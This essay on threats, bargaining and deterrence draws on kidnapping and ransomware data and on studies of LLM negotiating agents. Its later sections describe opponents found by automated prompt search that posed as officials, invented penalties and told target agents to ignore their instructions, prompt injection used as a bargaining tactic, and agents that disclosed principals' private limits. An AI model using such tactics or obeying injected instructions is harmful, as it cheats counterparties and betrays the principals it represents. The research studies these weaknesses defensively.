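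This is close to the distinction between a warning and a threat. The wiki page *ultimatum game* says that an agent shouldn't reliably give in to a robot that somebody programmed to reject less than $9 out of $10, but that it would be silly to refuse a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain. Similarly, a reader of Samin's post noted that a lender who repossesses a house when the mortgage goes unpaid is usually just protecting its own interests.

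The distinction makes sense in theory, but applying it requires knowing why the threatener can't back down. Companies already have customers deal with service staff who have no power to negotiate. An agent facing such a representative can at least ask who would profit from a concession. If someone would, that person probably chose a representative who can't negotiate, and the agent should consider whether giving in would encourage more people to do the same.

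### Commitment races

A harder problem for refusal is that Alice has an incentive to commit before she looks at Bob's policy. A commenter on Samin's post who is involved with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, said that the target and the threatener seem at first to be in symmetric positions, because any reason the target has to ignore the threatener's strategy is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's. Cooperation among targets could strengthen the case for refusal, but other factors could weaken it.

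In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this might go wrong. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely dictate terms, as in the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

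An agent is "second" if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Learning about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, and both agents are under pressure to commit before they have thought much about it.

They can also commit without knowing that the other is doing the same, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying by different theories of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

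These can differ a lot. Suppose one available deal gives the first agent 5 and the second agent 10. Each extra unit for the first agent takes two units from the second, until the first has 10 and the second has nothing. The Nash solution gives the first agent 5 and the second 10, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each of them about 6.7. If the second agent insists on 10 and the first on 6.7, each can justify its demand with a respectable formula. Each also regards the other as a bully, so they will fight if they have already bound themselves to punish bullies.

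Kokotajlo expects some readers to object that capable agents would foresee the danger of commitment races. He answers that the agents would all gain if they all waited and learned more, but each still gains by committing early, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. Others may object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He thinks AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by changing their own code, and that reputation might restrain them less. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and his case rests on reasoning rather than observed races.

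There is no agreed solution either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed one, but a note added within days describes a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. According to the note, the proposal may still stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding might also help, because each side could withdraw after seeing what the other had done, but the two sides might then race over the timing.

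### Accepting unfair deals some of the time

An agent that flatly refuses to accept less than a fair share can lose a deal over a slight, honest disagreement about what is fair. If it thinks its share of 10 units is 5 and the other party will offer only 4.99, they both end up with nothing.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests a compromise. Suppose an agent considers 12 units each to be fair, and both sides get 8 if they can't agree. The agent should refuse an offer of 9 for itself and 14 for the other side, because otherwise everyone who knows its policy will propose the same. It should also refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other side, even if the other side sincerely believes that split is fair. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side. The other side then gets less than the 12 it would have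 received by accepting the agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own, and both sides still get more than 8.

Under this rule, an agent gets less than its fair share only when the other side does too. The rule excludes giving in to blackmail, since a successful blackmailer ends up ahead. The other side's alternatives also matter. When a seller offers a buyer only half the usual quantity at an unfair price, the reduction doesn't hurt the buyer if the other half is available next door on the same terms.

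When the parties can't choose a smaller deal, the agent can reject an unfair one with some probability. In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides 10 units and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 units each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep 6. If the responder accepts five times in six, the proposer gets 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, the same as from a fair proposal. If the responder accepts slightly less often, the proposer earns less on average than a fair proposal would have brought.

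| Proposer keeps | Acceptance must stay below | Responder's average at that limit | How often people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no limit | 5.00 | 96% |
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 79% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 45% |
| 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 27% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 20% |

The last column comes from experiments reported in *ultimatum game*. People were much harsher towards greedy proposers than the rule requires, and a proposer who kept 9 averaged only 1.80 against them. The rule loses less from honest disagreements because a proposer who keeps 6 still gets a deal about five times in six.

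Graded acceptance saves much less against threats than against unfair splits. A proposer can still gain 5 units by offering a fair split, so the responder can accept unfair splits often without making them more profitable than fair ones. A threatener gains nothing if she makes no threat, so the agent must give in rarely enough to keep her average profit from threatening below zero. In the running example, this means giving in less than 20% of the time, which is only slightly better for the agent than never giving in.

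The rule also assumes a single offer. Readers of Samin's post pointed out that a proposer who can try again may open with a terrible split and improve it a little after each rejection, so the responder ends up with at most a fair deal and often less. Even if the responder rejects every later offer that is less than fair, a proposer can open by asking for 9, succeed half the time and settle for 5 otherwise, which averages 7. Samin suggested rejecting such a proposer's first offers and applying the rule only to the final one. But a proposer may have a legitimate reason to improve its offer, such as learning that its alternative is worse than it thought, and the responder may not be able to tell whether the reason is legitimate.

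LLM agents are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often choose their words partly at random. If an agent gives in to 19% of messages and treats each one afresh, a bluffer who sends five versions of the same threat has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. To use graded acceptance safely, the agent would have to decide once per dispute and remember the result.

Yudkowsky took the idea of a fair share as given, and nobody has derived the full strategy from a formal decision theory. *ultimatum game* acknowledges this. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the same acceptance rule to bargaining between voters and a candidate, relies on theorems that it describes as unproven. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises part of the approach by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, but it also leaves open which outcomes belong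 in the set.

### Bargaining solutions that resist threats

Bargaining theories are meant to calculate the fair share, but many of them reward the ability to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, discusses one such solution, called the CoCo value. The CoCo value bases the division on a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other side's.

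In the earlier button example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to destroy all of Bob's money. In the contest she presses the button, which leaves her $9,500 ahead. The CoCo value then divides the full $20,000 so that she keeps that lead, giving Alice $14,750 and Bob $5,250. Bob loses $4,750 because Alice could press the button, even though she never does.

In 2022 Diffractor introduced an alternative, the ROSE value, designed to resist this. According to one of its theorems, giving players buttons that destroy other players' payoffs does not change the ROSE division, however powerful the buttons are and even if only one player has a working one. Alice and Bob would therefore keep $10,000 each.

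To use the ROSE value, the parties have to agree on which actions are open to each of them and what every combination of actions is worth to each of them. They then have to compute the result, which becomes very hard with many players. They may also find several ROSE divisions and have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor acknowledged that the ROSE value doesn't deal with every conditional threat and continued to look for a replacement.

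The outcome also depends on when the parties start bargaining. One reader imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and must either sell it to Alice or throw it away. The reader calculated that the ROSE value sets the price at one cent, which doesn't cover the flour. A sensible baker would agree on a price before baking, but a supplier who has already delivered the parts may not be able to.

Bob's agent will rarely know enough for any of this from a single email sent by a stranger. Even graded acceptance requires the agent to estimate what the threatener would gain from a concession and what she would lose by carrying out the threat. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in. Following that advice still requires the agent to recognise a threat, and its principal to be able to survive the harm if the threatener wasn't bluffing.

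## Has refusing to pay deterred kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

If the argument for refusal is right, people known never to pay should receive fewer threats. In 2012 David Cohen, a senior US official, said that hostage takers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons, almost certainly because they understood that they would get no ransom.

### Kidnappings after concessions

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested Cohen's claim on politically motivated kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They compared the United States and the United Kingdom, which publicly refuse to pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany and Italy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives their figures for how often a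 kidnapping ended in a concession:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The researchers modelled the monthly number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and estimated when that rate shifted and how it responded to kidnappers' earlier successes. They concluded that concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and to 26% to 57% more over the whole period. In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a press release from the researchers' university, Sandler says that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one".

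The press release also says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that didn't pay. This is misleading, because the 87% is an estimate of how much kidnappings of Americans and Britons would have increased if their own governments had made concessions. The estimated increases were 80% for the European Union and 72% for the ten paying countries, but eight of those ten are EU members, so the two estimates are based largely on the same cases.

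The difference in concession rates is also fairly small. By the profit condition, cutting *q* from 24% to 11% changes a kidnapper's decision only if he loses the equivalent of about 12% to 31% of the ransom when the target refuses. Incentives may therefore explain only part of the increase. Sandler also points out that ransoms give kidnappers the resources to take more people, so paying could lead to more kidnappings even if kidnappers learned nothing about who was likely to pay next.

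### Why Jenkins doubts that refusal deters

Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking at RAND since 1972, found little evidence that the US policy reduces kidnappings. A database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016 lists kidnappings of 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The US and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, lead the list. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* similarly found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It counts 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons taken hostage since 2001.

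These totals can't settle the question either, because they don't show how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach. If twice as many Americans as Germans work in dangerous places, kidnappers who ignore nationality will take twice as many Americans. Brandt and his co-authors could accept both counts and still say that more Americans would have been taken hostage if the United States had paid. Sandler said that Americans would be the top target whatever their government did.

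The disagreement is partly about who paid. In *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, Gilbert (2018) says there is significant evidence that governments cheat when their own citizens' lives are at stake, with France, Spain and Switzerland reportedly the worst offenders in Europe. The US government has let families and companies pay, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. A researcher may therefore record a refusal in a case where the kidnappers received money, or classify a country as refusing even though kidnappers have good reason to expect payment from someone else.

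Kidnappers also often take whoever is available. A 2015 West Point study that Jenkins discusses found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but didn't seem to affect who was taken. In conflict zones, criminal gangs sometimes kidnap anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups. Jenkins mentions anecdotal evidence that al-Qaeda took many Europeans after 2001 because it was operating in former French North Africa, where they were easier to reach. If so, kidnappings of people from paying countries could have increased because of where the group operated, and that increase could appear in the model as an effect of ransoms.

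Many kidnappers also want something that a refusal doesn't deny them, such as publicity, a shield against bombing or an excuse to kill the hostage and blame the government. According to *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, insurgents make no demand in a vast number of their kidnappings. These kidnappers are among the determined threateners, represented by *r* in the earlier comparison of policies. The data don't give a usable estimate of *r*, though, because the database lists the perpetrators as unknown in 118 of the 356 American cases. Jenkins thinks most of them were criminal gangs after cash.

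With an average of only eight American cases a year, even a large deterrent effect could be hard to see. The number of cases fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the following decade, when the United States kept to its policy more closely. But kidnappings in Colombia had dominated the earlier total, so the fall may not reflect deterrence.

### The effects of giving in

Jenkins is more confident that concessions encourage kidnappers than that refusal deters them, although he admits that he is on "soft ground". One of his examples is Brazil, where the government released 15 prisoners in September 1969 in exchange for the kidnapped US ambassador. It released 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was kidnapped that December.

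Argentina's government refused to pay ransoms, so guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and the companies paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could raise a million dollars or more, while guerrillas in neighbouring Uruguay had to rob about 30 banks to raise that much. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but it did not protect company executives.

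Jenkins believes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their groups does more to reduce kidnapping than any ransom policy. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. That finding doesn't directly contradict Jenkins, since a group can lose members and keep operating.

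Refusing to pay can also cause more deaths than it prevents. According to the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Suppose ransom policy explained the whole difference. If such groups took 100 hostages from a country that refused to pay, they would kill 47 of them. If the country paid instead and kidnappings rose by 87%, the groups would take 187 hostages and kill about 22.

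The calculation probably overstates the harm of refusing to pay, because Jenkins attributes part of the difference to the groups' hatred of the United States, and because it ignores the people whom terrorists kill with ransom money. But even a strong deterrent effect may not justify refusal if refusing greatly increases the harm to each hostage.

### When the hostage is too valuable

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to commit to never negotiating. In their model, the government also decides how much to spend on making attempted hostage-takings fail. This spending supports that commitment because, if most attempts fail, kidnappers need a better chance of payment when they do take a hostage for an attempt to be worthwhile.

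But as *Terrorism and game theory* explains, the pledge can be "time inconsistent". If kidnappers capture a valuable enough hostage, the government would rather break the promise it had wanted to make.

Suppose kidnappers demand 100, and the government values the reputation it would lose by breaking its pledge at 150. The government will refuse if it values the hostage's return at less than 250, and otherwise pay. If it values one hostage in five at more than 250, kidnappers who take people at random will be paid 20% of the time, which is the break-even rate in the running example. Kidnappers who can choose their victims will be paid more often if they take the people the government values most.

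The Reagan administration broke the American pledge in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing Americans held in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages, but kidnappers took others whom they could trade.

One remedy is to make the pledge harder to break. *Terrorism and game theory* mentions heavy punishment and a constitutional amendment as ways to restrain a government. In the example above, if the government puts the loss of a hostage at 1,000, it will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 900. A punishment large enough for most cases may therefore be too small for the hostages the government values most, who are also the ones kidnappers most want to take.

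Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a while, also with little apparent effect. A ban may also lead families to negotiate in secret, since they have strong reasons to pay and prosecutors are reluctant to charge them.

### Ransomware payments are falling

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to encrypt or steal a victim's data and hold it for ransom. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments fell for the second year in a row in 2025, to about $820 million. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate the company has recorded.

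These figures are a vendor's estimates, and they depend on which attacks and payments the company can detect. The British government thinks many significant cases go unreported. A fall in payments also doesn't show that attacks have fallen, or that deterrence caused the change. For example, victims with better backups would have less reason to pay, whatever their policy on paying.

Ransomware gangs may still profit if only 30% of victims pay. If an attack costs the same whether or not the victim pays, a gang makes money on average as long as each attack costs less than 30% of the ransom. The payment rate could fall much further before attacks became unprofitable, especially if software makes them cheaper.

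### Bans on paying

Two US states, North Carolina and Florida, have banned government bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's 2021 law, the first of its kind, also restricts communication with attackers. The security vendor Panda Security's blog post *UK Government Leads Global Fight Against Ransomware with Public Sector Payment Ban* reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in the state in the first half of 2022, including two cities and three colleges, and that none paid. But attack rates have fluctuated since the law took effect, and Panda Security considers it hard to tell whether the ban has deterred anyone. Ten refusals are also weak evidence for a gang that judges only by results, since they are consistent with a true payment rate as high as 26%.

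On 3 December 2026, the United Kingdom's government announced that it would go further and ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the ban should make these organisations less attractive targets. The government itself already had a policy of not paying, as CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* notes, so the ban would extend this policy to many more organisations and give it legal force.

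The ban isn't law yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* says that it will be part of the National Security Bill, but that the government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban. According to Help Net Security, the BBC reported that penalties would include fines and that the ban would also cover threats to publish stolen data. Such threats, like the one to publish Bob's customer records, stay worthwhile for attackers until almost nobody pays.

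Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that in a public consultation that began in January 2025, 72% of respondents backed the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Several specialists disagree. At a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, some participants said that most attackers don't specifically target the UK. British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the global total, so gangs could lose all their British income without having to change their business much.

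Gangs may also turn to companies outside the ban, as guerrillas did in Argentina. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* argues that gangs would target private companies and suppliers. Essential services often depend on such suppliers, so an attack on a private laboratory that is still allowed to pay could harm a hospital.

Attackers would also need to know whom the ban covers. Novosti Mira's *Лікарням, школам і електростанціям у Британії заборонять платити викуп хакерам* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's report, says that the government will keep its full list of critical infrastructure operators secret and inform each one individually. This may make it harder for attackers to find important targets, but gangs have no reason to avoid an operator if they don't know it is banned from paying. Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*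 reports that the security minister has also promised national security exemptions. If gangs expect an exemption when the damage is bad enough, they have a reason to cause more damage.

### How far the evidence applies to LLM agents

Kidnappers may not know or believe a government's policy on paying. An LLM agent's policy should be easier to make known, since threateners can test a copy of the agent. But people who send threats in bulk may not bother to test. Like ransomware gangs that attack any vulnerable computer, they would hardly notice a refusal unless many of their targets used the same model.

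The data also combine two effects of a ransom, which rewards kidnappers and pays for their next operation. If an agent gives in by approving bad code or moving a meeting, the threatener learns that threats work but receives no money to make more of them, so the 64% to 87% increase can't be assumed to apply to agents. The two effects are also easier to separate for agents. Researchers could measure the effect of the reward directly by letting simulated threateners choose between agents that give in and agents that refuse, although real criminals might behave differently.

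Displacement applies more directly. If Bob's agent always refuses but Bob can pay, Alice has a reason to threaten him instead, or to make a threat serious enough that the agent passes it on. Bob then wants an exception to the firm rule he wanted beforehand, as a government does when a valuable hostage is taken.

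## How far can hard bargaining push LLM negotiators?

Most of the evidence that LLM agents concede too much comes from ordinary bargaining, in which the other side makes an extreme opening offer, refuses to compromise or turns hostile, but doesn't threaten to harm anyone. Whether agents give in to explicit threats is a separate question.

Suppose Alice offers Bob $5,000 for his van and won't go higher, but Bob would rather keep it than sell for less than $8,000. By the baseline test, this is a poor offer, not a threat. Bob loses at most a deal by refusing a hard bargainer, but if he refuses a committed threatener, he can end up far worse off than if he had given in.

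Because an agent loses so little by refusing a hard bargainer, some concessions are plain mistakes. If the agent sells for $8,200 when Alice would have paid $10,000, it has bargained badly but Bob still gains. If it sells for $5,000, Bob would have been better off without an agent. An agent that makes this mistake when it loses nothing by refusing may well give in when it has a lot to lose. But an agent that haggles well could still give in to every committed threatener.

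### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An agent can do well against the opponents its developer tried and still lose heavily to someone who studies it. Its exploitability is how much an opponent can gain at its expense by playing the best possible reply. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper listed for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examines exploitability in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players choose how much to pay towards a shared good. Researchers can calculate each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The LLM agents systematically departed from this equilibrium. They conceded too much and were vulnerable to strategic pressure and to anchoring, the influence of an opening figure on later decisions.

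*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such weaknesses can cost. GPT-5.2 played the opponent against six target models, including GPT-5.2 itself. A program wrote variants of the opponent's instructions, tested each against the target and kept those that earned the most, with profit as the only criterion. Nobody told the opponent to lie or apply pressure. The search ran for five rounds, each with three variants of each of up to four prompts, so it tried at most about 60 variants, and it didn't change any model's weights.

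In their bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Making a deal costs each player 30, which leaves 40 to share, so an even split gives each a gain of 20. If they don't agree, both get zero.

| Target | Opponent's average gain before the search | Opponent's average gain after the search | Target's average gain after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
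| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, the opponent earned little more than it would have from an even split. Afterwards, all six targets made a loss on average, although any of them could have ended with zero by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units in a deal that cost it 30.

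GPT-5.2 was the only target that sometimes refused a deal. A completed deal always gives the two players a combined gain of 40, so the averages imply that about seven of its 20 games ended without one. When GPT-5.2 did agree, it lost about 20. The opponent's true average gain against GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from about 25 to 53.

The other three games followed the same pattern. In one, the target sold a computer rental that cost it 40 to provide, and the opponent valued the rental at 80. After the search, five of the six targets sold below cost on average. In another, the players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 while the opponent paid nothing. In the third, an auction for an item worth 30 to both bidders, the opponent's average gain rose from 4–15 to 17–29, depending on the target.

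A search over a few dozen prompts was enough to make targets that had looked competent accept losses. Alice could run a similar search in her private tests of a copy of Bob's model, though it might work less well if Bob's instructions differed from the ones she tested.

However, much of what the opponent learned was not hard bargaining. Wang and colleagues describe its main tactics as negotiation-style ones, such as urgency and plausible constraints, but their examples also include messages in which it posed as an official, misdescribed how the game calculated gains, or told the target to ignore its instructions. Sometimes it invented penalties, as when it posed as an auditor and said that a target that didn't pay the full amount could be blacklisted. That is close to a threat, but it depends on a false identity. The researchers grouped the messages by tactic but didn't report what each tactic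 earned, so their results don't show how much the invented penalties contributed.

### Comparing tactics one at a time

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested bargaining tactics one at a time using SovereignNegotiation-Bench. An agent negotiates a refund, a medical bill, a deposit or a sale for a simulated principal, who sets a limit on acceptable terms and gives the agent some private information. The agent must ask the principal before accepting an offer close to the limit. The other side is a program that follows fixed rules for making concessions, so every model faces the same opponent. Liu tested 17 open-weight models in 205 situations under seven tactics.

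The main measure is faithful success, which requires an agent to reach an agreement within its principal's limit if one is possible, and otherwise to make no agreement. The agent must also avoid every scored breach of duty: agreeing to terms worse than the limit, acting without a required approval, or disclosing private facts or the limit itself.

| Tactic | What the other side does | Faithful success | Change, in points | Change in breach rate, in points |
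|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Bargains normally | 38% | – | – |
| Lowballing | Opens with an extreme offer and concedes slowly | 30% | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Falsely claims that its offer is final | 29% | −9 | +3 |
| Extraction | Asks for the limit or a private fact, often on a pretext | 35% | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | Falsely claims that its offer will expire | 37% | 0 | +1 |
| False authority | Invents a law or policy that caps its offer | 38% | +1 | 0 |
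| Prompt injection | Puts instructions for the agent in its message | 25% | −12 | +16 |

(The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.) Stonewalling reduced faithful success more than lowballing did, but that doesn't necessarily mean more agents gave in, because an agent also fails if it misses a good deal. When an institution such as an insurer stonewalled, agents could always escalate the case but did so only 56% of the time. Breaches rose by 3 points under stonewalling, which may be chance, and by 6 points under lowballing, which is stronger evidence that pressure led agents to do something they shouldn't have.

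Lowballing and stonewalling also make it harder to reach a good deal because they change how the other side concedes, whereas the remaining tactics change only what it says. Of these, false urgency and false authority had almost no effect, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that deception raised approvals by more than 30 points. The results differ possibly because offers in Liu's benchmark kept improving whatever the other side claimed, so an agent could ignore the claim and keep bargaining. An agent that reviews code or requests may not be able to ignore a false statement in this way.

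Prompt injection did the most damage on average, but it wasn't the most effective tactic against nine of the 17 models. Ability also varied widely, with faithful success across all tactics ranging from 6% for the weakest models to 75% for the best. Even with a cooperative opponent the average was only 38%, so many of these agents failed without any special pressure. Liu tested models with up to 120 billion parameters, but not the leading commercial models.

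Nearly all the models were better at keeping to the limit than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, they agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of episodes, but revealed it to the other side in 2% to 80%. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) similarly reports that small OpenAI models acting as sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

To measure how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit, Liu used a rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the available gain. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly that limit. Current LLM opponents often fail to exploit such information, so this is a worst case. Disclosure could be just as damaging after a threat, because a threatener who learns how much Bob would lose if she carried it out can raise her demand almost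 to that amount.

A rule against conceding doesn't solve the problem. Liu also tested a "hardball" agent that never conceded, and the other side walked away in 97% of scenarios. The agent achieved faithful success in only 13%, mostly where no acceptable deal existed. An agent with rules to share useful evidence, escalate when the other side claimed its offer was final, and ask for approval when needed achieved faithful success in 92%. A policy of refusing threats therefore has to leave the agent free to compromise in ordinary bargaining, which requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary bargaining.

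### What quick concessions cost

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 bought from and sold to one another. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products. For 400 of them, the buyer's maximum price was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. For the other 200, any deal meant a loss for at least one side.

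As a buyer, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest. In each round, it raised its bid by an average of 67% of the gap between its last bid and the most it could pay. OpenAI's o3 averaged 47%. If both could pay up to $100 and opened at $60, Flash's next two bids at these average rates would be about $87 and $96, while o3's would be about $79 and $89.

Flash captured 24.3% of the available gain when it reached a deal, the lowest share of any buyer, while o3 captured 47.2%. Flash conceded quickly but still completed only 86.4% of the purchases that could have benefited both sides, compared with 98.0% for o3. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. Flash also negotiated for the fewest rounds, which may help explain why it missed more deals.

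These are associations among only five models, which differ in many ways besides how fast they concede. The pattern also doesn't hold for sellers, where Flash did reasonably well, with 57.6% of the gain and a deal rate of 94.9%. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it had much more room to come down because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs.

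The 200 products without a possible gain test more directly whether an agent can refuse. Most models almost always refused. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5% of these negotiations and Flash in 9.5%. When o3 sold to itself, it never went below cost. Refusal rates measured against weak opponents can therefore overstate how reliably an agent refuses, as Wang and colleagues also found with their optimised opponent.

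Holding out has a downside too, because delay reduces the value of a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), LLM agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, while a mathematically rational benchmark needed 1.25. With the loss from delay included, the agents realised 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

### Knowing what the other side wants

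Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that misunderstanding an opponent does not explain why agents concede too much. They had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials they gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

A seller with this list could have conceded terms that mattered only to the buyer and asked for a higher price in return. In its written reasoning, the model often identified the buyer's priorities early and correctly. Yet informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones, and their buyers did better. The sellers used the information to accommodate the buyer without getting enough in exchange. The final terms also followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed either side's actual priorities.

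An agent could fail in the same way after a threat. It might work out what Alice wants and why, then look for a way to give it to her. Teaching an agent to recognise threats may therefore not be enough to make it refuse them. This is an inference from car sales, though, and the researchers didn't test it.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained MBA students on cases from a business-school negotiation course, though they still list robustness as an open problem. This result doesn't rule out heavy losses against an optimised opponent, because a student who meets a model once in class can't test dozens of approaches and keep the most profitable one.

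### Hostile and desperate opponents

Early experiments suggested that an LLM agent could gain by behaving badly. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of games called NegotiationArena. They had an ordinary GPT-4 agent play against one copy told to insult and humiliate its opponent, and another told to fake desperation and beg.

Bianchi and colleagues found that pretending to be desperate improved an agent's payoffs by about 20% against the standard GPT-4. In an ultimatum game over $100 with several rounds of offers, a hostile agent came out ahead in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the hostile persona, because more of its games ended without a deal. They also found strong anchoring in a sales game, with a correlation of 0.716 between the first proposed price and the final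 one.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, partly repeats the finding about hostility. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often, but among completed deals, warm agents claimed less and dominant ones claimed more.

This agrees with the earlier result that toughness can win better terms and that unfriendliness loses an agent deals. It isn't a direct replication, because dominance differs from insulting people, and the researchers compared instructions that participants had written, which could differ in other ways. They also used a small model that is now old, and they didn't test faked desperation.

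Neither persona has to make threats. A desperate agent asks for sympathy, and an agent that concedes to it may be trying to help. The hostile agent's results are a better guide to threats because they show why an opponent's success rate can mislead. The hostile agent won most of its decided games but earned no more on average.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the same demand with and without a threat, so we cannot tell whether an agent that meets a demand after a threat has given in to the threat or would have agreed anyway.

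Liu's design could supply the comparison, since it already runs each situation under several wordings with everything else held constant. One version would contain only the demand, and a second would add a threat to harm the principal if the agent refuses. A third would use equally hostile language without threatening harm, to show whether tone alone makes a difference. In a fourth, the same harm would follow whether or not anyone made a demand, and the agent could avoid it by taking the step demanded in the other versions. This would show whether the agent treats threats differently from warnings. Researchers would have to repeat the test with several models and set-ups because, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cautions, results from negotiation benchmarks can depend heavily on both.

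How often Bob's agent gives in without a threat also matters to Alice, because she can make her demand without one. In the running example she demands 100, and carrying out her threat costs her 25, so she breaks even if the threat succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose Bob's agent meets the demand 30% of the time without a threat and 40% of the time with a committed threat. Alice then averages a gain of 25 with the threat, but she would average 30 without it.

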